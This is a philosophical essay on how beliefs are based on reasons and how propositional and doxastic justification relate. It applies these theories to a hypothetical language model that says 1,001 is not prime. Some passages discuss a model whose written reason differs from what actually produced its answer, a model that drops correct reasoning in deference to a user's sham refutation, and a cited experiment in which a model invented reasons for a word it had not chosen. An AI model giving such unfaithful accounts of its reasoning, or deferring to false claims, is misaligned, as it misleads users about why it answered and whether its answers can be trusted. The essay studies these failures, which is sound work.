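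McCain's theory has the same problem if the only variables are the cue, the factorization and the answer. Suppose we remove the cue from Model A and it still answers "No", but it stops giving that answer when we also remove the factorization. The factorization would then look like an actual cause even if it was only a backup. To distinguish a cause from a backup, McCain's test must include the steps between each state and the answer, such as whether the component that uses the factorization was active.

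In practice, a researcher also has to know about the cue before she can remove it. The model's explanation describes the factorization but gives her no reason to look for a rule about first and last digits. If deleting the factorization has no effect, the model could resemble either A or B, and she won't know what else to delete.

She would also need evidence from when the cue is present, as the five-legged table illustrates. Suppose the center leg is slightly too short to reach the floor. It carries no weight, but if we saw off the corner legs, it will catch the table, and we might wrongly conclude that it was supporting the table before. Sliding a sheet of paper under the leg beforehand would have shown that it wasn't. With a model, the researcher can record the activations while it answers normally and check whether the component that uses the factorization is active. But the component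 might be active without affecting the answer, so to establish basing she would also have to change the component's output while leaving the cue in place, and see whether the answer changes.

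## Theories that require a belief about one's reasons

A man says his lawn has moles. When a neighbor asks why he thinks so, he points to the holes, hillocks and collapsed tunnels. The neighbor then asks whether these are good reasons to think a lawn has moles, and the man says he has no idea. In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, Leite says he can't fully imagine this conversation unless the man is joking. He asks how these signs could be the man's reasons if the man doesn't regard them as reasons.

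Deleting states from a network, as in the example of Models A and B, can show at most what an answer depends on. It doesn't show what the model makes of its reasons, and doxastic theories hold that this matters for basing. Philosophers have made three different claims about the meta-belief that a reason is a good one:

- A meta-belief is enough for basing, whether or not the reason causes the belief. Joseph Tolliver holds this view.
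- A meta-belief is necessary, but the reason must also cause the belief. Robert Audi holds this view, and so does Helen Longino according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although Korcz groups her with Tolliver. Ye's account belongs here too.
- A meta-belief is one of two ways to base a belief on a reason, and causation is the other. This is Korcz's own view.

Leite is harder to classify. He argues mainly that basing requires the person to believe that the reason supports the conclusion. But he also holds that someone who acquired a belief in some other way can make a consideration his reason by sincerely citing it in the belief's defense, which is close to Tolliver's view.

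The belief that Leite requires is usually about the world, such as "Holes like these indicate moles", rather than about the thinker's own mind. For a language model, the corresponding belief would be that a number with a divisor such as 7 isn't prime, which is ordinary arithmetic. Bondy and Carter require much more, since their condition concerns the thinker's own beliefs.

### Tolliver's three conditions

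Tolliver (1982), in *Basing Beliefs on Reasons*, wanted an analysis that avoids his own pendulum objection to Swain but still counts the proof as a basis of the superstitious lawyer's belief. On his account, a person bases her belief that b on a reason r if and only if

1. she believes both b and r,
2. she believes that the truth of r is evidence for the truth of b, and
3. if she now came to believe r for the first time, she would become more confident that b is at least as likely as she currently takes it to be.

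None of these conditions requires r to cause the belief, so the lawyer's proof can be a basis. The third condition is meant to determine which belief is based on the other. If the physics student learned the pendulum's length for the first time, she would become more confident about the period she calculated from it. Tolliver claims that learning the period would not make her more confident about the length, because she needs the length to calculate the period.

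That depends on how she learns the period. If a friend timed the swing and told her it took two seconds, this would help confirm that the pendulum is one meter long, and the third condition would hold in both directions.

Miss Not is a bigger problem for Tolliver. She believes that Mansour's fingerprints are on the weapon and that this is evidence of his guilt. She would also have become more confident of his guilt if she had just learned about the fingerprints. She therefore meets all three conditions, so the account implies that she bases her verdict on the fingerprints, although she reached it because Mansour looks suspicious. Tolliver could reply that she has never connected the evidence with her verdict, but she presumably has, since she can defend her vote with it.

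The standard counterexample to the claim that a meta-belief is enough for basing concerns Ezekiel, a cult member who believes whatever his leader, Exidor, tells him. When Exidor declares that faith in God is a good reason for all of Ezekiel's other beliefs, Ezekiel accepts this too. It would be strange to conclude that Ezekiel now believes that grass is green because he believes in God. In Korcz's earlier version, Exidor instead tells Ezekiel that all his beliefs *are based* on his belief in God, which shows that a person can be wrong about what his beliefs are based on. The later version shows that a person can believe something is a good reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason.

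### Audi's combination of cause and meta-belief

Audi distinguishes a reason that guides a belief from one that merely has the belief as an effect. In his 1986 account, which Korcz quotes in full, a person believes p for a reason r if and only if

1. she believes both p and r,
2. she believes that r supports p, or something to that effect,
3. these beliefs about r and its support for p together fully explain why she believes p,
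4. she is disposed to attribute her belief to them without having to infer this or search for reasons,
5. they don't produce or sustain her belief by accident, and
6. they don't do so through an alien intermediary.

On this account, Ezekiel's belief that grass is green isn't based on his belief in God, because his belief in God doesn't explain why he thinks that grass is green. For the same reason, Miss Not's verdict isn't based on the fingerprints.

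Audi argues that the second condition is needed because reasons are selective in what they lead people to believe. A driver who hears his brakes squeak concludes that they are worn. He concludes that he is being a nuisance only if he also believes that squeaky brakes make someone a nuisance. Korcz replies that a belief's content and the beliefs around it already limit what it can cause. If the belief that a mug is blue could lead to any other belief whatsoever, it would no longer be the belief that the mug is blue. Korcz seems right, because a network that goes from "7 divides 1,001" to "1,001 is not prime", but not to "1,001 is even", is selective even if it has no belief about support.

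Korcz also gives counterexamples to two of Audi's conditions. In one, Korcz gets caught up in a Pepsi commercial and comes to believe that Pepsi is good because its ads are clever. If he ever had the thought that clever ads show a soda to be good, he would find it ridiculous and reject the ads as a reason. Until then, he believes Pepsi is good because of the ads and will readily say so, but he doesn't believe that the ads support this conclusion, as Audi's second condition requires.

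The other counterexample targets the fourth condition. Wiley has looked at so many pictures of roadrunners that his head is full of them. Driving through the desert, he sees a small blur cross the road and concludes that it was a roadrunner, because he knows that such blurs in this desert probably are. He then mistakenly thinks that he saw the bird clearly, and he would cite this clear view if asked. His belief is based on the blur and his knowledge of the desert, but he would never cite these as his reasons.

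Wiley's case is the more persuasive of the two, because his mistake about himself is harder to explain away. A defender of Audi can say that the man watching the commercial does treat cleverness as a sign of quality while he is excited, and that people often hold opinions they would reject on reflection.

### Korcz's two ways of basing a belief

Korcz's own theory, from 2000, allows either a cause or a meta-belief to establish basing. In the somewhat simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a belief is based on a reason that the person now has if and only if at least one of the following holds:

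- *The causal way.* The reason helps to cause or sustain the belief through a chain made up only of her beliefs, other reasons and inferences, and she has not rejected the reason.
- *The reflective way.* She believes, or is directly aware, that the reason is a good one for the belief. Both the reason and the belief help to explain why she thinks so, again through a chain inside her mind, and she has no contrary meta-belief.

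A person rejects a reason when she comes to believe that it is no longer a good one and has no meta-belief that contradicts this. Suppose someone believes that Pablo Neruda is a great poet because Neruda was a revolutionary and every great poet is a revolutionary. He later realizes that the conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, but by then he also believes that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that everyone who wins it is a great poet. He still accepts the old premises and the conclusion, but he now bases the conclusion on his beliefs about the prize.

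The reflective way includes the lawyer, who endorses the proof because he has examined it. It excludes Ezekiel, since he holds his meta-belief because of Exidor's word and not because of his belief in God and his belief about grass.

Critics may object that the theory is ad hoc, since it joins two unrelated conditions with an "or" to accommodate an awkward example. Defenders reply that basing a belief on a reason means taking account of how the reason bears on the belief, which people can do either by being moved by the reason or by reflecting on it. A purely causal theory, they claim, would make reflection superfluous.

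The reply overstates the difference. On a causal theory, reflection matters whenever it changes or helps sustain a belief, as it usually does. It is superfluous only in the disputed cases, where it does neither. If Miss Not reexamines the fingerprints and judges that they support her verdict, Korcz must say that the verdict is now based on them, even if her suspicion alone still sustains it. People who share Lehrer's intuition about the lawyer may accept this, but others will say that she has found a good argument for something she believes on other grounds.

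### Children, animals and the tortoise

A small child can believe that her father is home because she heard the car, and a dog apparently can too. Neither seems to have the concept of evidence that Tolliver's second condition requires. One reply requires less than a full belief about evidence. Audi allows that a child can take a reason to be such that, if it is true, the conclusion is true too, and Korcz accepts a direct awareness of support like the one in Moser's theory. Leite replies instead that adults can have a kind of justification that dogs and two-year-olds lack, because adults can deliberate and be held responsible for what they believe.

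Leite's reply works for responsible belief, his subject. It is less satisfying as a defense of a theory of basing, because the car leads the child to believe that her father is home, just as it would an adult. If her belief has a basis without a meta-belief, we need a reason to think that the same belief in an adult would not.

Another objection comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 story about Achilles and a tortoise that keeps demanding further premises. If a person can infer q from p only if she also believes that p supports q, she may seem to need another belief, that p and the claim that p supports q together support q, and so on forever. Leite answers that the belief about support isn't a premise. For example, a person sees litmus paper turn red and infers that the solution is acidic. She goes by her belief that red litmus indicates acid in drawing this conclusion, but her only premise is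 that the paper turned red.

Miracchi Titus and Carter argue in *What the Tortoise Should Do* that even if the belief about support isn't a premise, it must play some role in the inference. If it merely causes the conclusion, it works like what they call a "widget", a mechanism that produces beliefs without the thinker appreciating why they are reasonable. If the thinker must also regard the belief about support as making the inference appropriate, the regress starts again. They conclude that basing can't be explained by adding one more attitude, because what matters is how the thinker gets from the reason to the belief. So a researcher who found a state in a network that represents "a number with such divisors isn't prime" would still have to find out what the network does with it.

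### Neta and Keeling on knowing one's reasons

Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring* tries to make the thinker's view of the reason part of what explains the belief. So-Hyun sees a dog and believes it is a Chinese Crested because she recalls that hairless dogs that look like this usually are. She noticed the dog only because her friend Adede pointed and named the breed, but she doesn't trust Adede about dogs. Adede's remark isn't So-Hyun's reason for her belief, even though it is good evidence and helps explain why she has the belief.

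So-Hyun could lose her justification in at least three ways. She might get evidence that the dog belongs to another breed, or that she misremembers what Chinese Cresteds look like. Or an eminent statistician might assure her that her evidence, though all true, doesn't support her conclusion. Neta calls this last kind *side defeat*, because it challenges the link between reason and belief without challenging either one directly. He argues that a theory of basing should explain why side defeat can remove her justification.

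On his account, R is the reason for which a person believes something if and only if she mentally singles out the connection between R and her belief as what justifies the belief, and R explains her belief *in virtue of* her doing so. He compares this to saying "I hereby pronounce you husband and wife" at a wedding, which creates the relation the words describe. The "in virtue of" condition is meant to exclude deviant causal chains. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to let go of the rope that holds his companion, and this desire makes him so nervous that he lets go. Even if he regarded the desire as justifying what he did, it would explain his action through his nerves, not through his regarding it that way. Miracchi Titus and Carter reply that such a mental representation could itself work like a widget, so including it in the process doesn't guarantee that the thinker appreciates the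 reason.

*Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating* (Keeling 2022) defends a requirement that can be added to several theories. If someone with ordinary adult capacities believes q for the reason that p, she must be in a position to form a justified true belief that p is her reason, though she need never form it. Infants and animals are exempt. An adult would be surprised to have a belief with no idea where it came from, but Milton the cat isn't surprised when beliefs simply come to him.

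Keeling gives the example of Oscar, whose obsessive-compulsive disorder makes him believe that every table is dirty. The table in front of him is covered in crumbs, and he recognizes them as good evidence. His medication has started to work earlier than he expected, so the crumbs now help to sustain his belief. If asked, he would still say that the disorder forced the belief on him. The crumbs are a cause of his belief, and he has the meta-belief that they are good evidence for it, but Keeling denies that he believes for a reason.

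It is at least as natural to say that Oscar, like Wiley, is wrong about himself, and that he believes the table is dirty partly because of the crumbs. Keeling argues that people must be able to identify their reasons to check them and revise their beliefs. This is a good argument that a responsible believer needs self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that a belief has no basis when the believer lacks self-knowledge.

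### A model that writes "No, because 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13"

Suppose a user asks whether 1,001 is prime and the model writes "No, because 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13". The "No" comes first, so the written equation didn't cause it, but activations that represented the factorization might have. The theories give different results for two models that both write this sentence. In the first model, a false rule about digits produced the "No", but the model believes that the factorization supports it. In the second, the factorization produced the "No", but the model has no belief about what supports what.

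| Theory | Digit rule produced "No"; model believes the factorization supports it | Factorization produced "No"; model has no belief about support |
|---|---|---|
| Tolliver | Based on the factorization, if learning it would raise the model's confidence | Not based on it |
| Leite | Based on it, if the model sincerely cites it in defense of "No" | Not based on it |
| Audi | Not based on it | Not based on it |
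| Korcz | Based on it, once the model endorses it because of the factorization and the answer | Based on it |
| Neta | Not based on it | Not based on it |

According to Korcz's and Leite's theories, the basis of the answer from the model that used the digit rule can change during the conversation. When the model first writes "No", only the digit rule supports the answer. If the model then produces and endorses the factorization, a second "No" at the end may be based on the factorization, even if the digit rule would have produced the same word.

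This kind of basing doesn't much help a user decide whether to trust the model's next answer. When asked about 1,021, which is prime, the model with the digit rule will again write "No". It does believe that the factorization of 1,001 supports its earlier answer, but that belief doesn't control what it answers. The other model, which has no belief about support, may well get 1,021 right.

### Evidence of a meta-belief

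A model's use of the word "because" is weak evidence that it has any belief about what supports its answer, since it may only have learned the phrasing. Calling a proof conclusive is weak evidence of understanding it for the same reason. Three kinds of test could help to distinguish a meta-belief from learned phrasing.

A researcher could reword the question to test whether the model has a belief about divisors and primes or has learned only a phrase. She could ask whether someone who has found that 7 divides 1,001 still needs to look for other divisors before deciding whether it is prime. She could also ask what follows from 1,003 = 17 × 59, or have the model correct a pupil who says that 1,001 might be prime despite being 7 × 143. A model with the belief should give consistent answers, while one that has learned only a phrase should do worse as the questions move further from the usual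 wording.

A user could test a model by suggesting bad reasons for a correct answer, such as that 1,001 isn't prime because it is odd, because it equals 1,000 + 1, or because it equals 3 × 337. The model should agree each time that 1,001 isn't prime but reject the reason. The first two reasons are true but irrelevant. The third is false, since 3 × 337 is 1,011, but it would be conclusive if it were true. To explain this difference, the model has to separate the truth of a reason from the support it would give, which takes more than checking whether the answer is right.

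*Refutation.* Suppose the model says that 1,001 isn't prime because a table of composite numbers lists it. Neta's distinctions suggest two ways to attack this reason without giving evidence that 1,001 is prime. The researcher could show that the table doesn't list 1,001, or that someone filled it with random numbers. Either way, the model should stop citing the table, though it may keep its answer if it has another reason. She should also include sham refutations, such as claiming without support that 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,011. A model that gives up the correct factorization in response is deferring to the user.

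Passing all three tests would show that a model can tell good reasons from bad ones. A skeptic could still say that the model has only a very general skill at moving from one statement to another, with no belief about whether one supports the other. But Leite leaves open whether tendencies to accept inferences require such beliefs, or perhaps even amount to them, so a skill this general might be enough for his theory. The tests are less informative about Audi's theory, because a model can judge reasons well and still have produced this particular "No" from the digit rule.

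Some models may fail by endorsing whatever reason the user supplies. Such a model resembles Ezekiel because it calls the reason good on someone else's word. On Korcz's theory, its endorsement doesn't establish basing, even when the reason is excellent. The model may also lack Ezekiel's settled conviction. If one user says that 1,001 isn't prime because it is odd, another says that oddness has nothing to do with it, and the model agrees with both, it probably has no meta-belief.

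Agreeing with a user isn't always deference of this kind. A teacher may point out a divisor to a pupil, who may then see for herself what the divisor shows. To distinguish deference from this kind of agreement, the researcher can have the user propose good and bad reasons with equal confidence. If the model accepts only the good ones, the user's word doesn't explain its endorsements.

### Models' reports of their internal states

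None of these tests requires a model to know anything about its own activations. The belief about support that Leite requires concerns numbers, and a model could have it without any access to its own workings. Audi's fourth condition and Keeling's requirement instead concern whether the thinker can tell which reason the belief was based on.

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models can detect a change in their own activations. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, then added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, a technique called *steering*. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. A detection counted only if the model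 reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to basing. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Its report therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, as we would hope given Keeling's requirement. But this dependence also let Lindsey make the model claim a word it had not chosen.

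In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options, such as apartments or loans, according to randomly generated preferences, for example about how much natural light matters compared with quiet surroundings. The models could then report with some accuracy how much weight they gave each feature, and further training made the reports more accurate.

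This is evidence that a model can sometimes tell what its choices depend on, but not that it has a meta-belief. The weights were random, so a model could correctly report that light counts heavily in its choices without believing that it should. The reports also concerned a general tendency, whereas Audi's and Keeling's conditions concern the reason for a particular belief. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

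A more direct test would use a model that sometimes answers "No" about 1,001 because of the digit rule and sometimes because of the factorization. A researcher could produce each case by suppressing the other state, then ask the model why it gave its answer. If it cited the digits in the first case and the divisors in the second, it would be in a position to learn its reasons in something like Keeling's sense. If it also said that the digits were a bad reason, it would also show a meta-belief. If it wrote "because 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13" both times, it might still believe that the factorization is a good reason, but we could not tell from its explanation which state had produced the "No".

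## Whether having justification can be defined by the ability to believe justifiably

Turri argues that a belief may not be doxastically justified even if a person holds it because of a good reason she has, contrary to the orthodox formula. His example uses two more jurors from the Mansour trial, Miss Proper and Miss Improper. Both know the trial evidence and consciously reason from it to the conclusion that Mansour is guilty. Miss Proper judges that the evidence makes his guilt overwhelmingly likely. Miss Improper also thinks the evidence makes his guilt overwhelmingly likely, but only because of her reading of tea leaves.

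Unlike Miss Not, Miss Improper uses the evidence and treats it as evidence. Her belief still doesn't seem justified, because she would have relied on worthless evidence just as readily if her reading of the leaves had favored it.

One could answer that the tea leaves are an extra, bad basis, and that the formula should cover only beliefs based entirely on good reasons. Turri replies that people seldom believe anything for good reasons alone, so the formula would hardly ever apply. He also gives a case without an extra basis. Mr. Ponens and Mr. F. A. Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. From these two premises alone, each infers that the Spurs will win. Mr. Ponens uses *modus ponens*, the rule that allows us to infer B from "if A, then B" and A. Mr. Lacy uses "modus profusus", Turri's invented rule that allows us to infer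 anything from any two premises. Lacy has drawn the right conclusion from the right premises, but his belief isn't justified.

Turri adds that no theory of basing removes the problem, because we can stipulate that the premises cause both men's conclusions in a nondeviant way and that both men believe the premises are an excellent reason for their conclusions.

The stipulation is harder to accept than it looks, because Lacy's rule would also have let him conclude that the Spurs will lose. The rule therefore can't explain why he concluded that they will win. Something else, such as hope, must have led him to that conclusion, so his belief isn't based on the two premises alone. A more restrictive bad rule avoids this difficulty. Suppose Lacy thinks that "B if A", together with any other fact about the same team, establishes B. This rule requires two premises and allows only one conclusion, but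 it would allow the same conclusion if the second premise were that the Spurs have new uniforms.

A language model can make Lacy's mistake. If it writes "1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13" and then answers "No" only because of the multiplication signs, it has used a bad rule to reach the right answer from a conclusive reason. On theories that count the equation as a basis of this answer, the orthodox formula implies that the answer is justified.

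### Proper basing

The simplest repair is to require *proper* basing, in which the person believes for the reason and uses it in the right way. Turri compares believing to carpentry, where good tools and lumber don't guarantee a good deck. Demircioglu (2019), in *The priority of propositional justification*, argues that the orthodox view never denied this. He distinguishes psychological basing, in which a person uses a reason in some way, from epistemic basing, in which she uses it in an epistemically adequate way. Firth, who introduced the terms "propositional justification" and "doxastic justification", already required a belief to arise in a way that corresponds to how the evidence supports it.

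The word "properly" needs an explanation, just as "in the right way" did for deviant causal chains. If a properly based belief is just one whose basis makes it justified, the formula is uninformative. *Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (Volpe 2017) suggests two explanations and doesn't choose between them. One is that the belief must come from a genuine logical or probabilistic competence. The other is that it must come from reasoning that someone could justifiedly believe to carry justification from the premises to the conclusion. The first is more promising because the second uses justified belief to explain justified belief.

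Requiring competence gives the right result for Lacy, whose rule leads from truths to falsehoods, but it may not be enough. Silva and Oliveira discuss Miss Stubborn, a juror who reasons exactly as Miss Proper does, but only after Sherlock Holmes has told her that the facts don't make Mansour's guilt likely. Holmes is a known expert who happens to be wrong this time, and Miss Stubborn has no ground for doubting him except her own less reliable judgment. She is as competent as Miss Proper, but her belief doesn't seem justified. A defender of the competence account can say that Holmes's testimony removed her propositional justification, so she no longer had good enough reasons for her belief. Philosophers who think that her original evidence still justifies the conclusion must instead add a condition for proper basing.

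Demircioglu also considers a stricter requirement on propositional justification, under which the Spurs' victory is justified for Lacy only if he can infer it from what he knows. If he can't use modus ponens, he never had propositional justification, and the formula doesn't apply to him. This reply fails if Lacy can use modus ponens but uses his bad rule on this occasion. He then has both the reasons and the ability to infer from them, so we need proper basing to explain what went wrong.

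### Turri's reversal and Goldman's definition

Because these cases suggest that the way a person uses her reasons matters so much, Turri proposes to explain propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification, rather than the reverse. He claims that if a proposition is justified for someone, this is *because* she currently has at least one way of coming to believe it that would give her a doxastically justified belief. For example, Mr. Ponens's conclusion is justified for him before he draws it, because he knows the premises and can use modus ponens.

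Goldman made a similar proposal in 1979. He called propositional justification *ex ante* (beforehand) and doxastic justification *ex post* (afterwards). On his definition, a person is ex ante justified in believing p if and only if

- a reliable belief-forming operation is available to her, and
- if she applied it to her total cognitive state at that time, she would very soon believe p, and this belief would be ex post justified.

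An operation is reliable, roughly, if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Goldman's "if and only if" makes having such an operation both necessary and sufficient for propositional justification. Turri claims only that whenever someone has propositional justification, she has it because she has a suitable means.

Turri has a good reason to stop there. Suppose a logic student knows the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" but hasn't yet proved De Morgan's law that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A or not B". He could come to believe justifiably that he has proved the law by going through the proof and then reflecting on what he has done. But he isn't justified in believing this beforehand, when it isn't true. Goldman could answer that the student would be reflecting on a later cognitive state, not the one he is in now. That answer works if proving and reflecting are separate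 operations, but the definition allows us to treat them as one.

The reversal has an advantage for beliefs that need no reasons. Turri thinks a person's belief that she exists is one. She can believe it competently without inferring it from anything, so his explanation covers it, but a formula that requires a belief to be based on reasons does not.

Still, as Volpe points out, the examples of the jurors and the basketball fans show only that using reasons badly prevents a belief from being justified. The orthodox order of explanation is compatible with this, because it explains a justified belief as one that the person properly bases on what gives her propositional justification.

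Hilary Kornblith has a different argument for starting with doxastic justification. Psychologists have found that people's everyday generalizations don't follow the rules of probability. According to Silva and Oliveira, Kornblith argues that if justified beliefs had to follow those rules, hardly any of these generalizations would be justified. He therefore starts with the mental processes that make beliefs justified. But these findings are a problem only if proper basing must follow the rules of probability, and it need not, because a rough habit may be a competence in the surroundings where people use it.

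Demircioglu argues that we don't have to choose between Turri's explanation and the orthodox formula, since both can be true. A fragile glass shatters when it strikes the ground, and it is fragile because it is disposed to shatter when struck. These claims are compatible, and so are the corresponding claims about justification. But the claims about justification can't both be definitions. If we define a justified belief as one properly based on what gives the person propositional justification, and then define propositional justification as the ability to form a justified belief, our definitions are circular.

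*The Intertwinement of Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (Melis, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of priority. One notion is conceptually prior to another if we need it to understand the other, and theoretically prior if a theory uses it to explain the other. For example, a theory of driving explains turning by the steering wheel, but a person can understand turning without having heard of steering wheels. Melis holds that doxastic justification is conceptually prior and propositional justification is theoretically prior. If Melis is right, Turri's account and the orthodox formula may be compatible, since Turri may have described how we understand what it is to have justification, while the orthodox formula describes what makes a belief justified.

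### Evidence without the ability to use it

People who have the evidence for a belief but can't form it are a problem for Turri's explanation. His own example is Ron, who knows that invading Iran would be catastrophically stupid, and that if invading would be catastrophically stupid, the United States ought not to do it. Ron has listened to so much right-wing talk radio that he is psychologically incapable of believing that the United States ought not to invade any country. He has no means of coming to believe that the United States ought not to invade Iran, yet that conclusion seems justified for him.

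Turri suggests that we ignore Ron's disability and ask what a normal human adult could infer. This standard is too low for Cedric, the world's most brilliant logician, who can easily discover theorems that no normal adult could. Turri therefore measures impaired people by the typical abilities of their kind, and exceptional people by their own abilities. The competent performance that explains the justification is idealized for both men, and in Ron's case it isn't his own.

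Silva objects to Turri's idealization with an example that Vahid (2016) retells in *A dispositional analysis of propositional and doxastic justification*. A human and a nearly human creature have the same evidence for p and appreciate it equally well, but neither can believe p. The human can't because of a drug, while the creature's inability is normal for its species. Turri's idealization seems to imply that p is justified only for the human. Vahid replies that Turri gives only a necessary condition, so it doesn't follow that p is justified for the human. He is right, but this hardly helps Turri, because the condition still rules out justification for the creature, whose evidence is just as good.

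Vahid responds by dropping the requirement of a means. On his revised condition, p is justified for a person only if, and because, she has adequate reasons such that, if she properly based a belief in p on them, the belief would be doxastically justified. Ron meets this condition because he could have based the belief on what he knows if he had listened to less radio. But now Ron's reasons mostly explain why p is justified for him, as they did on the orthodox view, and what he can do no longer matters.

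Volpe thinks that the dispute partly reflects different uses of the same words. To say that p is justified for a person may mean that the following people are justified in believing it:

1. the person herself, as she is;
2. any normal human reasoner with relevantly similar evidence and beliefs;
3. any human reasoner of at least normal ability who has similar evidence and is free of her mistaken beliefs;
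4. at least one actual human reasoner with similar evidence;
5. some possible human reasoner with similar evidence.

Volpe's example is Peppe, an Italian activist who knows that leaving the euro would be a disaster and that if it would be a disaster, Italy should not leave. A drug has impaired his logic, so he will believe whatever an online survey recommends. The conclusion that Italy should stay isn't justified for Peppe in his impaired state, but it is justified for him in the sense that any normal reasoner in his position could justifiably believe it.

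Volpe holds that p can be justified for a person as she is only if it is "reasonably easy" for her to form a justified belief in p. He explains this requirement by the purpose of the notion of propositional justification, without making doxastic justification more basic. People ask what they have justification to believe because they want to believe responsibly, and a justification they can't use gives them no guidance.

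Whether someone has justification for a mathematical claim can depend on how far we idealize their ability to believe it justifiably. In *Intersubjective Propositional Justification*, De Toffoli objects to Declan Smithies's view that everyone has propositional justification for every logical truth. She argues that this picks out the logical facts themselves, not a justification that anyone has. If we extend Smithies's view to arithmetic, a child who has just learned to count already has justification for believing that 1,001 is not prime.

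De Toffoli asks what a human of ordinary ability with suitable mathematical training could justifiably believe on the same grounds. Two cases motivate this standard, which lies between Smithies's and one that depends on each person's peculiarities. In the first, Jason can't grasp a colleague's proof because he is jealous of her, but her theorem still seems justified for him. In the second, the colleague is an alien whose proof has as many steps as there are atoms in the universe, and the theorem is not justified for Jason.

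She also argues that the grounds need not be flawless. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. De Toffoli thinks Kempe was justified in the meantime because his argument had satisfied competent mathematicians. On Smithies's view, Kempe had justification simply because the theorem is true, and so did people who had never heard of it.

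### Beliefs that would destroy their own justification

In other cases, a person can form the belief, but forming it would undermine their reasons for it. Turri considers Sanders, a physics student who knows that he has only ever considered the equation "force equals mass times acceleration". Sanders seems to have justification for believing that he has never considered the claim that force equals mass *divided by* acceleration, but he can't believe this without considering the claim. Turri answers that Sanders instead has justification for believing that he has never considered it *before*. Similarly, a woman who tells her therapist that she has never thought of divorce doesn't have to take it back just because the question made her think of it.

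This is a good answer for Sanders, but adding "before" doesn't help with a belief about the present. Suppose a woman hears rain on the roof, and reliable psychological tests show that she is in denial and doesn't believe it is raining. Her evidence supports both halves of Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". If she came to believe the sentence, she would believe that it is raining, and its second half would be false. She therefore has no way to believe it justifiably. Turri would have to deny that it is justified for her, while someone who thinks propositional justification is simply support from one's evidence would say that it is.

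Vahid compares such cases to "finkish" dispositions, which disappear when something triggers them. For example, a sorcerer might cast a spell that makes a fragile glass stop being fragile whenever someone strikes it. Vahid doubts that justification can be finkish, because there is no delay between forming a belief and its being justified. If believing something removes the reasons for it, the propositional justification disappears at the same moment. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what the woman had justification to believe before she formed the belief.

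A more serious problem for Vahid is that a disposition can be blocked without being removed. Suppose a man sees a red table but has an unfounded doubt about his color vision. Following Jim Pryor, Vahid holds that the man still has propositional justification because he has no reason for the doubt. But if the man believed the table was red on the basis of how it looks, while still doubting his vision, his belief would not be justified. This is a counterexample even to Vahid's revised condition. Vahid could exclude doubts that interfere with rational belief, but Pryor uses propositional justification to explain which doubts do so, which would make the definition circular.

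Vahid concludes that no "if she believed it, then..." statement can define propositional justification, just as no conditional can define fragility. This fits his view that propositional justification is a disposition. Volpe could instead deny that the doubting man has justification in the sense that matters for responsible belief, because he can't use it while he has the doubt.

### Whether a justified belief needs a basis at all

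So far, both sides have agreed that a belief held for a bad reason isn't justified. Silva questions this by comparing beliefs with actions. Jack feeds starving children only so he can later demand mildly exploitative favors from them. His motive is bad, but feeding them is still morally permissible, and many moral theories judge the act and the motive separately. If a justified belief is a permissible one, as many epistemologists think, we can treat Miss Not the same way. Her evidence permits her to believe that Mansour is guilty, so her belief would be justified, but she would be at fault for basing it on his looks and would deserve no credit for it.

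The usual objection is that Miss Not doesn't know that Mansour is guilty. Her belief is true, and it isn't true by the kind of accident that can keep a justified belief from being knowledge, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock. So it seems that she must lack justification. Silva answers that knowledge may have its own basing requirement, or that Miss Not may lack knowledge because she could easily have been wrong, since suspicious looks are a poor guide to guilt.

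Luis Oliveira defends the basing requirement by arguing that the comparison with actions fails, because people choose their actions but not their beliefs. On his view, to call a belief justified is to say that it meets an ideal, not that the believer chose within the rules. Philosophers have traditionally taken that ideal to be believing the right thing for the right reason. Silva and Oliveira note in their joint chapter that many epistemologists think beliefs can be subject to requirements because beliefs respond to reasons, even if people don't choose them. In *Response to Oliveira on Doxastic Justification and the Basing Relation* (2019), Silva says he had argued only that we lack independent grounds for the requirement, and he suggests another way to defend it.

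The dispute is partly about which status should be called "justified". Even if Silva's comparison is right, Miss Knowit still has something that Miss Not lacks, and we would need another name for it. But the comparison would make Turri's reversal pointless. If basing didn't matter, then once a proposition was justified for someone, any way of believing it, even a guess, would give her a justified belief. Her having a way to believe it justifiably would then no longer explain why the proposition was justified for her.

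### A factorization in 2 of 100 samples

To apply these views to language models, suppose that a model is asked whether 1,001 is prime and usually answers "No" because of the false digit rule. A researcher asks it 100 times. The program picks tokens partly at random, so the results differ, and in 2 of these *samples* the model writes the correct factorization and answers "No" because of it. A second model does this only when the user tells it to check for divisors, and a third does it only after further training.

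Two different models could produce the figure of 2 in 100. One rarely tries to factor the number but succeeds whenever it does, while the other tries every time and writes a wrong equation in 98 samples. The first model has a reliable procedure, though it seldom uses it, so it currently possesses a means in Turri's sense. Similarly, a juror who usually judges by people's faces may still be able to weigh evidence. The second model has no such means if it is only guessing at factors, since it would also write a "factorization" of the prime number 1,021. But if it can multiply its guesses out and reject the wrong ones, guessing could be part of a reliable procedure. The researcher can tell these models apart by looking at the failed samples and asking about other numbers.

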